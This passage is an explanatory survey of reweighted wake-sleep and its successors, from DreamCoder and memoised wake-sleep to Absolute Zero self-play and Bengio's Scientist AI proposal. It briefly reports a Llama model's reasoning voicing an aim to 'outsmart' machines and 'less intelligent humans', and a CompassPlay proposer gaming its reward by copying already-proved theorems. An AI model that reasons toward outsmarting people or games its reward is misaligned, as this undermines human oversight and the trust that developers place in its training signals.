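The wake update does not have this problem, since more guesses bring its answers closer to the posterior. Le, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow*, tested whether that matters in practice. They used models in which an early discrete choice determines which later choices exist, as in a computer program with "if" statements. Methods that replace a yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1 are unsuitable for these models, because the program would have to follow every branch at once.

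Le and colleagues always trained the generative model with the weighted wake phase, and trained the inference network with either the wake or the sleep update. Using both updates doubled the sampling and brought only minor improvements on their models. They compared this training with several methods that maximize L_K, including VIMCO, which reduces noise by comparing each guess with the others.

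The first test was a small grammar that generates sentences such as "astronomers saw stars with telescopes". The generative model had to learn the probability of each grammatical rule, and the inference network had to recover the parse tree from the sentence. The sleep update worked clearly better for both the model and the network, and it improved as K went from 2 to 20. The wake update improved only slightly, because the network rarely samples a tree that yields the right sentence, and weighting a few wrong trees doesn't produce a right one. VIMCO's inference network did not improve with K at all. One weakness of the comparison is that many runs got stuck generating enormous trees. Le and colleagues stopped each run at 100 hours, and on average only about six of the ten runs per method survived.

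In the second test, the model inferred how many handwritten digits an image contained (zero, one or two), then where and what they were. Le and colleagues compared only the wake update and VIMCO. The wake update improved steadily with more guesses, while VIMCO performed best at K = 10. The wake update also varied less between runs and produced better inference networks.

The third test shows most directly that the better update depends on how closely the model's fantasies match the data. The data came from 20 overlapping clusters on a line, with later clusters more common, and the model had to learn only how common each cluster was. When the model started with the opposite weighting, its fantasies came almost entirely from the first few clusters. The sleep update then did worst of all the methods, and the wake update with many guesses did best. When the model started with all clusters equally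 common, its fantasies were closer to the data and the sleep update beat the wake update.

Whether to drop the sleep update depends on the problem. Le and colleagues usually found bad questions more harmful than imprecise answers, and later researchers have often cited their work to justify leaving out the sleep update. But Le and colleagues advised using the wake update when the model's fantasies are far from the data, and the sleep update when good guesses are very rare. Both conditions can hold early in training, so neither update is a safe default.

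### What happens when the network guesses badly

The weights can correct only guesses that the network makes. Suppose the network gives rain a probability of 0.01 on a wet lawn, when the posterior is 0.69, and that K = 5. In 95% of rounds, all five guesses are "no rain". They receive equal weights, and the wake update lowers the probability of rain a little further. In the other 5%, usually just one guess is "rain", with a weight of 18 against 0.08 for each of the others. After normalization, that guess has 98% of the total weight, so the update depends almost entirely on one sample.

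The average update is still in the right direction, but it is small. Rain receives about 5% of the weight over all rounds, so the average push on the network is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. A wet fantasy in the sleep update gives an average push of 0.69 − 0.01 = 0.68, because rain occurs in wet fantasies with its posterior probability under the model.

The generative model also gets worse. If half of the real lawns are wet and the network is still correct about dry ones, training the model on these weighted guesses for long enough lowers p(R) from 0.20 to 0.04. Under the new model, the correct probability of rain given a wet lawn is 0.26 instead of 0.69, which is closer to the estimate of the network that overlooked rain.

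Le and colleagues observed a severe form of this in the cluster experiment and called it branch-pruning. With K = 2 and the unfavourable starting point, the model trained with the wake update gave no probability to the last five of the 20 clusters. VIMCO and two related methods lost the last two, and the sleep update lost the last ten. The sleep update trains the network to infer accurately under the current model. If that model hardly ever produces a cluster, the network's guesses hardly ever include it, and the model then receives no examples from which to learn it. With many guesses, the wake update avoided branch-pruning, but the sleep update did not.

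Drawing more guesses is not always practical. *Massively Parallel Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Heap, Leech and Aitchison, 2023) draws on a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of guesses needed for accurate weighting grows roughly as the exponential of KL(p||q). For one wet lawn and a network at 0.5, the divergence is only 0.076, which is harmless. But if the network must guess the causes of 100 wet lawns together, the divergences add up to 7.6, and the exponential is about 2,000. For 200 lawns it is about four million. Nearly all the weight then falls on one or two guesses, a problem statisticians call weight degeneracy, even though the network is only mildly wrong about each lawn.

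### Better guesses and better use of them

The simplest remedy is defensive importance sampling, which draws some guesses from a distribution other than the network's. Le and colleagues drew each guess from the network with probability 80% and from a uniform distribution over the clusters with probability 20%, then computed the weights using the mixture's probabilities. In the lawn example, the mixture raises the probability of guessing "rain" from 0.01 to 0.108, so 44% of rounds with five guesses contain at least one "rain" guess, compared with 5% before. The weight of a "rain" guess also falls from 18 to 1.7. In the cluster experiment, this version outperformed every other method with few guesses and matched the plain wake update with many.

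A uniform distribution needs a finite list of options, so it can't cover parse trees of unlimited size, but the model's prior can take its place. No weight can then exceed the likelihood p(x|z) divided by the prior's share of the mixture, which is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in the lawn example. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which every training sample comes from the prior and its weight is proportional to the likelihood. The network's own guesses then play no part in its training, so they can't reinforce its blind spots. But samples from the prior rarely explain a detailed observation, so the weights can degenerate for a different reason. The prior also offers little protection when the model itself gives a branch almost no probability.

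Heap and colleagues make better use of the guesses instead. They draw K values for each hidden cause separately and consider every combination. With 100 lawns and two guesses per lawn, there are 2^100 combinations, too many to list. But if the lawns are independent, the average weight over all combinations is the product of 100 averages, each over one lawn's two guesses. When causes depend on each other, a similar rearrangement still takes only polynomial time if each variable depends directly on only a few others. Heap and colleagues report considerable improvements over ordinary reweighted wake-sleep on film ratings and on records of New York bus breakdowns. A Helmholtz machine would benefit much less because each of its units depends on the whole layer above.

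Another approach builds a guess in stages. Sequential Monte Carlo extends several partial guesses a step at a time, discarding those with low weights and copying those with high ones, so samples concentrate on promising beginnings before any guess is complete. Tucker and colleagues identify Neural Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo, a method from 2015, as the extension of reweighted wake-sleep to data that unfold over time. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) also softens the weights when too few guesses dominate, by raising them all to a power below 1 before normalizing. With a power of one half, the "rain" guess on the lawn would get 79% of the weight instead of 98%. This steadies training but pulls the answer back toward the network's existing estimate.

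Another option is to keep some sleep updates. They repair a network that misses causes that are likely under its model, as the push of 0.68 against 0.04 shows. They can't restore a branch that the model itself now rarely or never generates, which is why sleep alone failed on the clusters. A defensive mixture handles that case, at least while the model still gives the branch some probability.

### Less noise and faster convergence

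Two other variants deal with the training process itself. Even when the network matches the posterior perfectly, the wake update keeps shaking it, because each round contains a slightly different set of guesses. Tucker and colleagues removed this noise for continuous causes. Like the variational autoencoder, their method traces how a small change in the network's weights moves each guess, and from there how it changes the importance weights. For a perfect network, every guess has the same importance weight, p(x), so moving a guess changes nothing and the update is exactly zero. Applied to importance weighted autoencoders, the same idea makes the ratio of signal to noise grow with K instead of shrinking. (Not everyone uses this repair: *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) handles the noise with an alternative estimator, the partially importance-weighted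 autoencoder.)

Tucker and colleagues' version of the wake update did slightly better than the alternatives at modelling MNIST digits. It also reduced noise in predicting the bottom half of a digit from the top half, but on that task reweighted wake-sleep became unstable late in training and fell behind methods with a single objective. Tucker and colleagues suspect that the separate objectives caused this, whereas Le and colleagues had found no evidence that lacking a single objective causes trouble. The half-digit result is a counterexample to that finding, though nobody has shown that the separate objectives caused it. It also concerns continuous causes, where the single-objective methods are strongest.

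Várady and colleagues addressed slow convergence. An ordinary gradient step changes the network's weights without regard to how strongly each change affects the probabilities it produces. The natural gradient corrects for this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures those effects, but inverting it usually takes far too much computation for a large network. In a Helmholtz machine, the matrix splits exactly into one small block per unit, so they could invert it without the usual approximations. They could also reuse it for 100 to 1,000 steps with almost no loss. On MNIST, each pass through the data took about 25% longer, but training was faster overall and ended at a better likelihood. The method changes neither the questions nor the weighted answers, so it does not protect against blind spots.

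### Language models as guessers

In the most recent descendants, both networks are language models or parts of one, and the hidden causes are pieces of text. *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains workflows in which a language model takes several intermediate steps between a question and its answer. The training data contain the questions and answers but not the steps, so the steps are the hidden causes. In the basic version, the model first attempts to answer from the question alone. If that fails, it is shown the correct answer and writes steps that would lead to it.

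The amortized version replaces this fallback with a trained inference network, a second workflow that proposes steps given both question and answer. Lin and colleagues weight its proposals by importance sampling and then reduce KL(p||q), following Bornschein and Bengio. With Google's Gemma 2 27B model, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 41.7% on FinQA, a set of questions about financial data, and from 32.0% to 34.0% on the question-answering set HotPotQA. On multilingual school mathematics, it rose only from 82.2% to 82.4%. These results are consistent with the idea that better guesses matter mostly where the basic method often fails to find any good steps, but three tasks and one model are weak evidence for it.

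Bouayad (2026), in *Weave of Formal Thought*, applies reweighted wake-sleep to program code. A parser tags the grammatical parts of each program, such as the beginning of a statement. The inference network selects which tags to keep, and the generative model learns to produce the code together with those tags. Dropping a tag shifts all the text after it, so the selection isn't differentiable, but the wake updates don't need it to be. Bouayad draws four sets of tags per program, then trains the inference network on all four, weighted, and the generative model on one picked at random according to the weights. Training the generative model on a single set saves memory, and Burda and colleagues had already used this shortcut in 2015. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) uses similar resampling to choose among candidate explanations for an action.

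Bouayad fine-tuned StarCoder2-3B, a language model for code, on ten programming languages. The method reduced the average prediction loss by 11.6% compared with fine-tuning on plain code, and the loss fell in every language. On Python it fell from 0.77 to 0.66, while a model trained to produce every tag did worse than one trained without tags, which suggests that the freedom to drop tags matters. Bouayad did not test whether the resulting programs run correctly, or compare reweighted wake-sleep experimentally with other ways of training the same tag selector.

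This system has no sleep phase. Bouayad gives the usual reason, that an untrained model generates misleading data, but concedes that this applies less to a language model that has already learned to write code. The deciding reason was that real code is abundant, so the network does not need generated examples. Bouayad suggests that a later version might restore the sleep phase to keep the inference network close to the model's posterior, which could make the importance weights less variable.

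## Systems that write and select their own training problems

Real code is abundant, but exercises suited to a particular learner are often scarce. A system that learns to write programs from examples may have only one or two hundred problems to practise on, too few for a large neural network. One response is to let the system build its own problem set and change the problems as it improves. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) give two further reasons for this in *Absolute Zero*. Experts may soon be unable to write good problems fast enough for ever stronger models, and a system more capable than humans might learn little from problems humans write.

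The idea of a system writing its own training problems predates language models. Zhao and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s, in which one agent invents questions for another to answer. Wake-sleep can already generate its own problems, since its generative model produces questions together with their answers. DreamCoder, a system from 2020, generates training problems this way. More recent systems have a language model write the questions, so they need another source for the answers.

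### How DreamCoder makes its own exercises

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) applied wake-sleep to inductive program synthesis, the problem of finding a program from a few examples of what it should do. In one task, the program must turn [7 2 3] into [4 3 8] and [3 8] into [9 4]. The solution is to reverse the list and add one to each number.

The examples are the observation x, and the program is the hidden cause z. For tasks like this one, the likelihood p(x|z) is 1 if the program reproduces every output and 0 otherwise. The prior p(z) comes from a library of functions, each with a weight that determines how often programs use it. A program built from a few common functions has a high prior probability, so the posterior favours short programs that work.

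DreamCoder starts with a basic programming language and a set of tasks that people provide, usually 100 to 200. The set must include both easy and hard tasks, with enough in common that solutions to the easy ones help with the hard ones. Training then cycles through a wake phase and two sleep phases.

In the wake phase, DreamCoder picks a random batch of tasks. The inference network takes the examples for each task as input and estimates which library functions the solution is likely to use. DreamCoder then tries programs in order of their probability under the network, running each one to check whether it works, until time runs out. It keeps up to five working programs per task, choosing those with the highest posterior probability.

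The first sleep phase, abstraction, updates the generative model by adding functions to the library. It looks for code that several solutions share, which is often hard to spot. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts one from every number have little visible code in common when written in the most basic operations. But both can be rewritten using "map", which applies an operation to each element of a list. There are about 10^14 ways to rewrite these programs, and DreamCoder represents all of them in a graph with about a million nodes. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the system, describes the aim as minimizing the combined length of the library and the solutions written with it. Hinton's group had likewise trained the Helmholtz machine to describe images in as few bits as possible.

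New functions can build on earlier ones. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find its largest element, then its nth largest, and finally to sort it. Using the learned functions, the sorting program needs five function calls, and the search finds it in less than ten minutes. In the original language the same program needs 32 calls, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

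The second sleep phase, dreaming, trains the inference network. Half of its examples are replays, which pair a real task with a solution from the wake phase. The other half are fantasies, which DreamCoder makes as follows.

1. It draws a random program from the library.
2. It takes some inputs from the real tasks.
3. It runs the program on those inputs. The inputs and outputs together become a new task.
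4. It searches for the most probable program that solves this task and trains the network to predict that program.

Suppose the random program drops the first number of a list and doubles the rest. Given [7 2 3] and [3 8], it returns [4 6] and [16]. These two input-output pairs form an exercise, and the program that produced them is certain to solve it.

### Why DreamCoder solves its fantasies again

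Step 4 departs from the original algorithm, which would train the network to predict the program from step 1. That program always works, but it may be clumsy. For instance, if it adds zero to every number before reversing the list, the search will replace it with one that only reverses the list. Without this replacement, the network would learn to propose many versions of the same program, and the wake phase would waste time trying them all.

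Ellis and colleagues tested this on small arithmetic programs made from 0, 1 and addition. When the network learned to predict the original random programs, 31.9% of the programs it generated added zero somewhere. When it learned to predict the most probable solutions, only 2.5% did. It also grouped long sums the same way 97.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% when it learned from the original programs.

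The drawback is that the network no longer approximates the posterior. A sleep phase that minimizes KL(p||q) spreads probability over all the working programs, while DreamCoder's version puts as much as it can on one of them. This suits a search that needs a single working program, but it would be a poor choice for estimating how probable the different explanations are.

Replays and fantasies make up for each other's weaknesses. Replays train the network on the tasks it actually has to solve, but there are few of them. Fantasies are unlimited and varied, but not very useful at first. When DreamCoder was learning to draw, most of its early fantasies were single line segments. After twenty cycles, they combined shapes from the library in ways that none of the real tasks did. As the library improves, the network gets better training problems and solves more real tasks, and the next abstraction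 phase can extract more functions from those solutions.

### What DreamCoder solved, and which parts mattered

Ellis and colleagues evaluated DreamCoder on six kinds of problem: lists of numbers, text editing, drawing with a simulated pen, building block towers, describing text patterns such as phone numbers, and fitting formulas to curves. The text-editing test used 108 problems from a 2017 competition. Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of them within ten minutes each. After training on 128 other tasks, it solved 79.6%, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Under the competition's own limits of an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best entrant. DreamCoder used one library for all the problems, although the competition supplied a different hand-made set of functions for each.

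The drawing and tower tasks show most clearly that DreamCoder needs both sleep phases, abstraction and dreaming. The full system solved nearly all of the test tasks, but it never solved more than 60% with either phase removed. Across domains, systems with deeper libraries tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79), and among systems with equally deep libraries, those with an inference network did better.

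This comparison does not isolate the effect of the fantasies, because the version without dreaming had no inference network and so lost the replays too. A more informative baseline trained a neural network only on random programs from the initial library, so its fantasies never improved. It also stayed below 60% on drawings and towers. That network had a different architecture, but the result is consistent with the view that fantasies help much more once the generative model has learned something.

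In two further experiments, DreamCoder started with less built-in knowledge. In the first, it started with arithmetic and basic list operations and had to find 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. It learned vector operations first, then a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravitation and electrostatic force. Its best run solved 93.3% of the tasks, but its average over five runs was 84.3%, only about three points above the average of its predecessor, EC2.

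The second experiment used a minimal version of the 1959 programming language Lisp and 20 introductory programming exercises. DreamCoder solved all 20 after about five days on 64 processors and rediscovered many standard tools of functional programming. This is probably its most striking result, but it is not evidence about dreaming, because Ellis and colleagues left out the inference network. They thought 20 problems were too few for it to be useful.

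DreamCoder writes some of its own training problems but does little to select them. It generates these problems, called fantasies, by sampling at random from its library, and people choose the real tasks. Ellis and colleagues noted that humans also invent problems out of curiosity or as stepping stones to harder ones, and they described building systems that do the same as an important next step.

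### Storing solutions in memoised wake-sleep

Replay requires a store of earlier solutions, and the store is useful even without new problems. Reweighted wake-sleep discards its guesses after each update, so it has to search for an explanation again when it returns to the same observation. Hewitt, Le and Tenenbaum (2020), in *Learning to learn generative programs with Memoised Wake-Sleep*, compare remembering explanations to viewing a puzzle picture of a dalmatian, which people struggle to see at first but then recognize immediately every time.

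Their algorithm keeps a separate memory for each observation x, containing the best M distinct programs found so far. One round works like this.

1. The inference network proposes several new programs for x.
2. The algorithm pools them with the stored programs, removes duplicates and keeps the M programs with the highest p(z,x).
3. It draws one program from the memory, with probability proportional to p(z,x), and trains both the generative model and the inference network on it. This is the replay step.
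4. In an optional variant, the inference network trains on a fantasy instead.

Hewitt and colleagues proved that updating the memory can only improve the evidence lower bound for the current model. To see why, let the memory take the place of q in the bound. Each stored program z_m then has probability v_m = p(z_m,x)/S, where S is the sum of p(z,x) over the whole memory. This gives

log p(z_m,x) − log v_m = log S

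for every stored program, so the bound is simply log S. Replacing a program with one that has a higher p(z,x) increases S. For a wet lawn, adding "no rain" to a memory that holds only "rain" raises the bound from −1.71 to −1.35, which is exactly log p(W).

A memory also helps with the blind spots of reweighted wake-sleep, such as the network that gives rain a probability of only 0.01 on a wet lawn and makes five guesses per round. With a memory, the network needs to guess rain only once. If the probability stayed at 0.01, the chance of this happening within 100 rounds would be over 99%. The memory would then hold rain with a weight of 0.69, and the average push on the network would be 0.68 instead of 0.04. In practice the first correct guess could take longer, because replaying "no rain" in the meantime makes the network even less likely to guess rain.

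The table shows results for two of the experiments, where K is the number of programs scored per round. Lower scores are better in every column. In the first experiment, the model had to describe 1,500 text concepts, such as dates and email addresses, from five examples each. The score is the negative log-likelihood of new examples, in nats. The second experiment used images that grow column by column according to a hidden rule, with a little noise. The score is the error in the estimated noise level, which rises when the model infers the wrong rule and attributes the mismatch to noise.

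| Method | Text, K = 2 | Text, K = 10 | Images, K = 2 | Images, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted wake-sleep, wake update | 87.1 | 85.0 | 10.27 | 2.43 |
| Reweighted wake-sleep, sleep update | 88.9 | 85.5 | 23.07 | 15.53 |
| VIMCO | 97.5 | 83.5 | 5.98 | 1.26 |
| Memoised, replay | 84.1 | 82.5 | 1.24 | 0.75 |
| Memoised, fantasy | 82.5 | 82.8 | 5.98 | 4.24 |

The memory helped in both experiments, especially when K was small. Fantasies did slightly better than replay on text with K = 2, but replay was far better on the images. This is likely because an image rule has 32 yes-or-no entries, so about four billion rules are possible. With fantasies, the network has to learn to recognize any of them, while replay only requires it to recognize the rules behind the actual images.

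Storage grows with the dataset, since each observation needs its own M programs. The method also relies on each observation having only a few good explanations. It can't store continuous quantities, such as the exact position of a block in a scene, because every sampled position is slightly different and the memory would fill up with near-copies of the best explanation.

*Hybrid Memoised Wake-Sleep* (Le, Collins and colleagues, 2021) solved this last problem by storing only the discrete part of each explanation, such as which blocks a tower contains. To score a stored list of blocks, the algorithm samples several sets of positions for them and averages the importance weights, as reweighted wake-sleep does to estimate p(x). The network trains on both replays and fantasies, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance between them.

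The hybrid method learned faster than reweighted wake-sleep and VIMCO, and ended with better models, on images of block towers with about 244 million possible arrangements. On artificial time series, it learned faster than reweighted wake-sleep, and VIMCO failed to learn the task well. Le and colleagues report that the method performs poorly when the continuous part is hard to infer, because poor samples make the score of every stored explanation unreliable.

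### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, a language model takes over the job of inventing problems. The same model acts as a proposer, which writes coding problems, and as a solver, which tries to answer them. Each problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. If the program squares a number, for example, the three types of task are:

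- deduction, in which the solver gets the program and the input 3 and must predict the output, 9
- abduction, in which it gets the program and the output 9 and must find an input that produces it
- induction, in which it gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program

For deduction and abduction, the proposer receives a few earlier problems and a request to write a different one. It writes a program and an input but not the output. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. If the program crashes, returns nothing, uses forbidden system functions or gives two different outputs, the system rejects the problem. Otherwise the output completes the problem, which goes into a buffer. For induction, the proposer takes a program from the buffer and writes new inputs and a description. The solver is given only half of the input-output pairs, so a program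 that only memorizes them will fail.

Python also checks the solver's answers. In an abduction task, it runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs, so both 3 and −3 are correct for the squaring program. The buffer also provides a form of replay, because old problems fill a training batch when the proposer writes too few valid new ones.

Both roles learn by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn more reward. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds at its problem over several attempts:

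proposer's reward = 0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, and otherwise 1 − the success rate

A problem that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts scores 0.875, and one it gets right in six scores 0.25. Badly formatted outputs receive penalties in both roles.

Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The table gives the average score, in percent, on coding and mathematics benchmarks before and after training.

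| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected mathematics problems. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though all the training problems were about code. Several models trained on mathematics problems were still better at mathematics, the best scoring 45.8. On Llama, training on human-selected problems also worked better, with an average of 20.5. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since every starting model had already learned from large amounts of existing text or code.

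The experiments give only modest support for training the proposer. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B as the starting model, the full method scored 46.8, compared with 45.4 when only the solver was trained and the proposer just followed its prompt. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's prompt lowered the full method's score more, to 43.8, and using only deduction tasks lowered it to 43.3. Variety among the problems seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to make them difficult.

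The Llama model also produced some worrying text. Its reasoning on one problem included the claim that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues saw several such cases and concluded that these systems still need human oversight, but they did not investigate the cause.

### Where the correct answers come from

A fantasy in DreamCoder has a correct answer by construction, because the program comes first and the task is whatever that program does. A question written by a language model may be impossible or ambiguous, and any answer the model supplies may be wrong. For deduction tasks, Absolute Zero avoids this problem by running the program in Python to produce the answer, which is then as certain as a fantasy's.

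*Tempo-Zero* (2026) extends this approach to training models to answer questions about videos. A program generates each video, so the order and timing of events are known exactly. The model then rewords the questions and writes the wrong answer choices. This adds variety, but the new wording may be ambiguous or give the answer away, so an automatic filter checks each question before training. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) extends the approach to optimization problems. The proposer writes a problem in ordinary language, along with a mathematical formulation and code to solve it. The solver sees only the description and has to reconstruct the formulation and code. Running the proposer's code gives a reliable solution to the formulation, but it can't show that the formulation matches the description.

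Some checkers can verify a correct answer but can't produce one. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a proposer writes simpler variants of mathematical theorems that the solver has failed to prove. Lean, a proof-checking language, tests the solver's attempts to prove these variants. A proof that passes shows that the variant is true, but if every attempt fails, the variant may be false or just too hard for the solver, and Lean's checks don't show which.

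When no checker exists, a system can have the solver answer several times and treat the most common answer as correct. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question is independently right with probability 0.6, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If that probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore improves the labels on questions the solver usually gets right and worsens them on questions it usually gets wrong. Attempts by the same model also tend to share mistakes, which makes agreement less informative than this calculation suggests.

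*Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains agents on long tasks in software environments and includes two ways of writing those tasks. Its main proposer first carries out a series of actions, then writes a task for which the resulting state is the correct outcome. A simpler variant writes the task without trying it, and takes the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct. The first method requires more work per task but guarantees that the outcome is reachable. Questions can also be based on existing text. According to *SPADE* (2026), PasoDoble does this with language-model pretraining data and kept improving past the point where R-Zero, which relies on voting, levelled off.

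### Results of the 2026 successors

*CompassPlay* (2026) provides the most direct test of whether Absolute Zero's proposer can be improved. It starts from the observation that two equally difficult problems may teach very different things. It therefore rewards the proposer for problems that would move the solver in a useful direction. Training on a problem changes the solver's weights in some direction, which the gradient gives. CompassPlay compares this with the direction that would improve the solver on 32 mathematics problems with known solutions:

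proposer's reward = cosine of the angle between the two gradients

The reward is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. As in Absolute Zero, problems that the solver always or never gets right don't qualify. The solver trains only on the proposer's coding problems, not on the 32 mathematics problems. The table shows average scores in percent, with Qwen2.5 Coder 7B as the starting model. These scores are not comparable with the earlier Absolute Zero scores because the benchmarks differ.

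| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| CompassPlay's reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Most of the improvement again came from training the solver. Absolute Zero's reward added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics. CompassPlay did better than Absolute Zero on all eight benchmarks, but its lead in average mathematics score was about as large as that score's variation between runs (a standard deviation of 2.9 points over three runs). The solver-only result comes from a single run. CompassPlay also drops part of the original idea, since it uses 32 problems supplied by people to determine which questions are worth asking.

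A second experiment, on theorem proving in Lean, exposed a weakness in this reward. The proposer based each new statement on a theorem that the solver had already proved, whose proof provided the direction for comparison. The easiest way to match that direction was to repeat the theorem. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible statements were close copies, many with only the names changed. Lean accepted their proofs because they were correct. Lowering the reward for statements that resembled the original suppressed the copying. With that correction, CompassPlay proved as many of the 3,323 target theorems as a method with a difficulty-based reward, using 40% fewer compute hours, though each method was run only once.

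On longer tasks, *Explorer-Zero* performed better than two other self-play methods in all three of its test environments, without any human-written training tasks. Rewarding the solver for completing parts of a task also helped. By the end of training, 22% of its attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% when only full completion was rewarded. Self-made problems were also useful preparation for human-written ones, so a developer with some human-written tasks could use both.

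### How far the resemblance to wake-sleep goes

All of these systems train on questions from a generator that changes during training, and most also reuse old problems. They differ in how they get the answers and in what the network learns to do with a question.

| System | Questions | Answers | What the network learns to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wake-sleep | Fantasies | The causes that produced them | The whole posterior |
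| Memoised wake-sleep | Real observations or fantasies | Stored programs, or the causes of the fantasies | The posterior, or its few best programs |
| DreamCoder | Solved real tasks and fantasies | The most probable program found | One best program |
| Absolute Zero | Problems that the model writes | Python's output or check | Any answer that passes |

Absolute Zero has no wake phase, so its proposer never has to match a set of real programs. Python ensures that the answers are right, but nothing in this stage of training makes the questions resemble those people ask. The proposer learns from the solver's success rate, whereas the generative model in the original wake-sleep algorithm gets no reward for producing fantasies that are hard for the inference network.

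The two also reward different kinds of answers. If the squaring program's output is 9, and the inputs 3 and −3 are equally likely, the posterior gives each a probability of 0.5, and a network trained on fantasies learns to do the same. Absolute Zero's solver earns full reward by answering 3 every time. A network that gave −3 zero probability in a sleep phase would have an infinite KL(p||q).

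## How the Scientist AI proposal would generate its questions

The Scientist AI is a proposal from Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper on reweighted wake-sleep, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal. It returns to the original aim of wake-sleep, a network that gives the whole posterior. Its hidden causes would include almost anything people can put into a sentence, such as whether a drug works or whether an action will cause harm. Nobody has a large collection of such questions with correct probabilities, so the system would have to generate much of its own training material.

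### A world model and an inference machine

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into two parts, each built from a neural network. The world model generates theories that explain the observed data. Each sample from it is a piece of a causal model, consisting of some statements about the world, their values, and which of them directly cause which others. The inference machine uses what the theories imply to answer questions.

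The world model should produce each theory with its posterior probability:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The prior, P(theory), shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival must make the data about a thousand times more probable to have the same posterior probability.

The inference machine averages over these theories. Suppose two theories of the lawn are equally probable given the data so far, one with rain on 20% of nights and the other with rain on 40%. To make a training example, the system draws a theory, simulates a night from it and hides whether it rained. In the long run, 34% of the simulated nights have wet grass and 27% have both rain and wet grass, so a network trained on them gives rain a probability of 0.27/0.34 = 0.79 when the grass is wet. The first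 theory alone would give 0.69 and the second 0.86.

This is a sleep phase with one extra draw at the start. A Helmholtz machine's fantasies all come from one model, so they don't reflect uncertainty about the model itself. Its network also answers only one type of query, whereas the inference machine is supposed to take any statements as given and answer questions about any others. According to Bengio and colleagues, the inference machine could in principle train on synthetic data alone, although they would also allow real data.

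The training method can also differ from that of a sleep phase. Bengio and colleagues favour generative flow networks (GFlowNets) and related methods, which don't need a sampled label for each question. These methods compare the network's probabilities with a target that is known except for its normalizing constant. A network that matches the posterior gives every cause the same importance weight, so a loss that penalizes differences between the weights is zero only at the posterior. The causes being compared can come from any source, so designers can concentrate training on cases where the network does badly.

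### Why rules should need less data than answers

The argument for synthetic data is that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. In Go, the rules fit on a page of code, but perfect play is beyond any computer and strong play takes a large neural network. A network that only imitates expert games can at best match the experts. AlphaGo surpassed them by training on games against itself, which it could generate without limit using the rules. Bengio and colleagues make the same argument about physics. The basic equations are short, and a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them, but predicting a molecule's properties from those equations takes enormous computation.

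If this holds generally, real data only need to identify the rules, and computers can generate the remaining training examples. Bengio and colleagues note that Wikipedia, and even the whole scientific literature, is small compared with the text used to train current language models. They conclude that compute is the only limit on training the inference machine. More simulated examples and a larger network should always bring it closer to the right probabilities, whereas a network that imitates human answers will eventually run out of them to train on.

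Go is a favourable example because people had already written down its rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when the system has to learn the rules itself. The methods they cite for sampling causal theories have so far worked only in specific domains, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. They support the claim that rules generally require fewer resources than answers mostly with examples, and say only that the pattern "probably has an explanation".

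The claim about compute also covers only how close the network gets to the posterior. If a town has too few weather records to tell whether it rains on 20% or 40% of nights, more compute only brings the network closer to the posterior probability of 0.79. That is the right answer given the evidence, but it will be too high or too low for the actual town.

The system may also fail to find the best theory with the compute it has. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The world model can evaluate a theory once it has sampled it, but it isn't guaranteed to sample the best one. As a partial remedy, they propose supplying every existing scientific theory as a candidate, so that the system at least doesn't overlook what people already know.

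### Errors in the synthetic data

A network trained on a model's output will also learn the model's mistakes, and searching for the best option makes this worse. Suppose a learned model of chemistry is right about nearly every compound but wrongly predicts that one is extraordinarily strong. A search through millions of compounds for the strongest will pick that one. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem and call such results "false treasures", because they exist only in the model.

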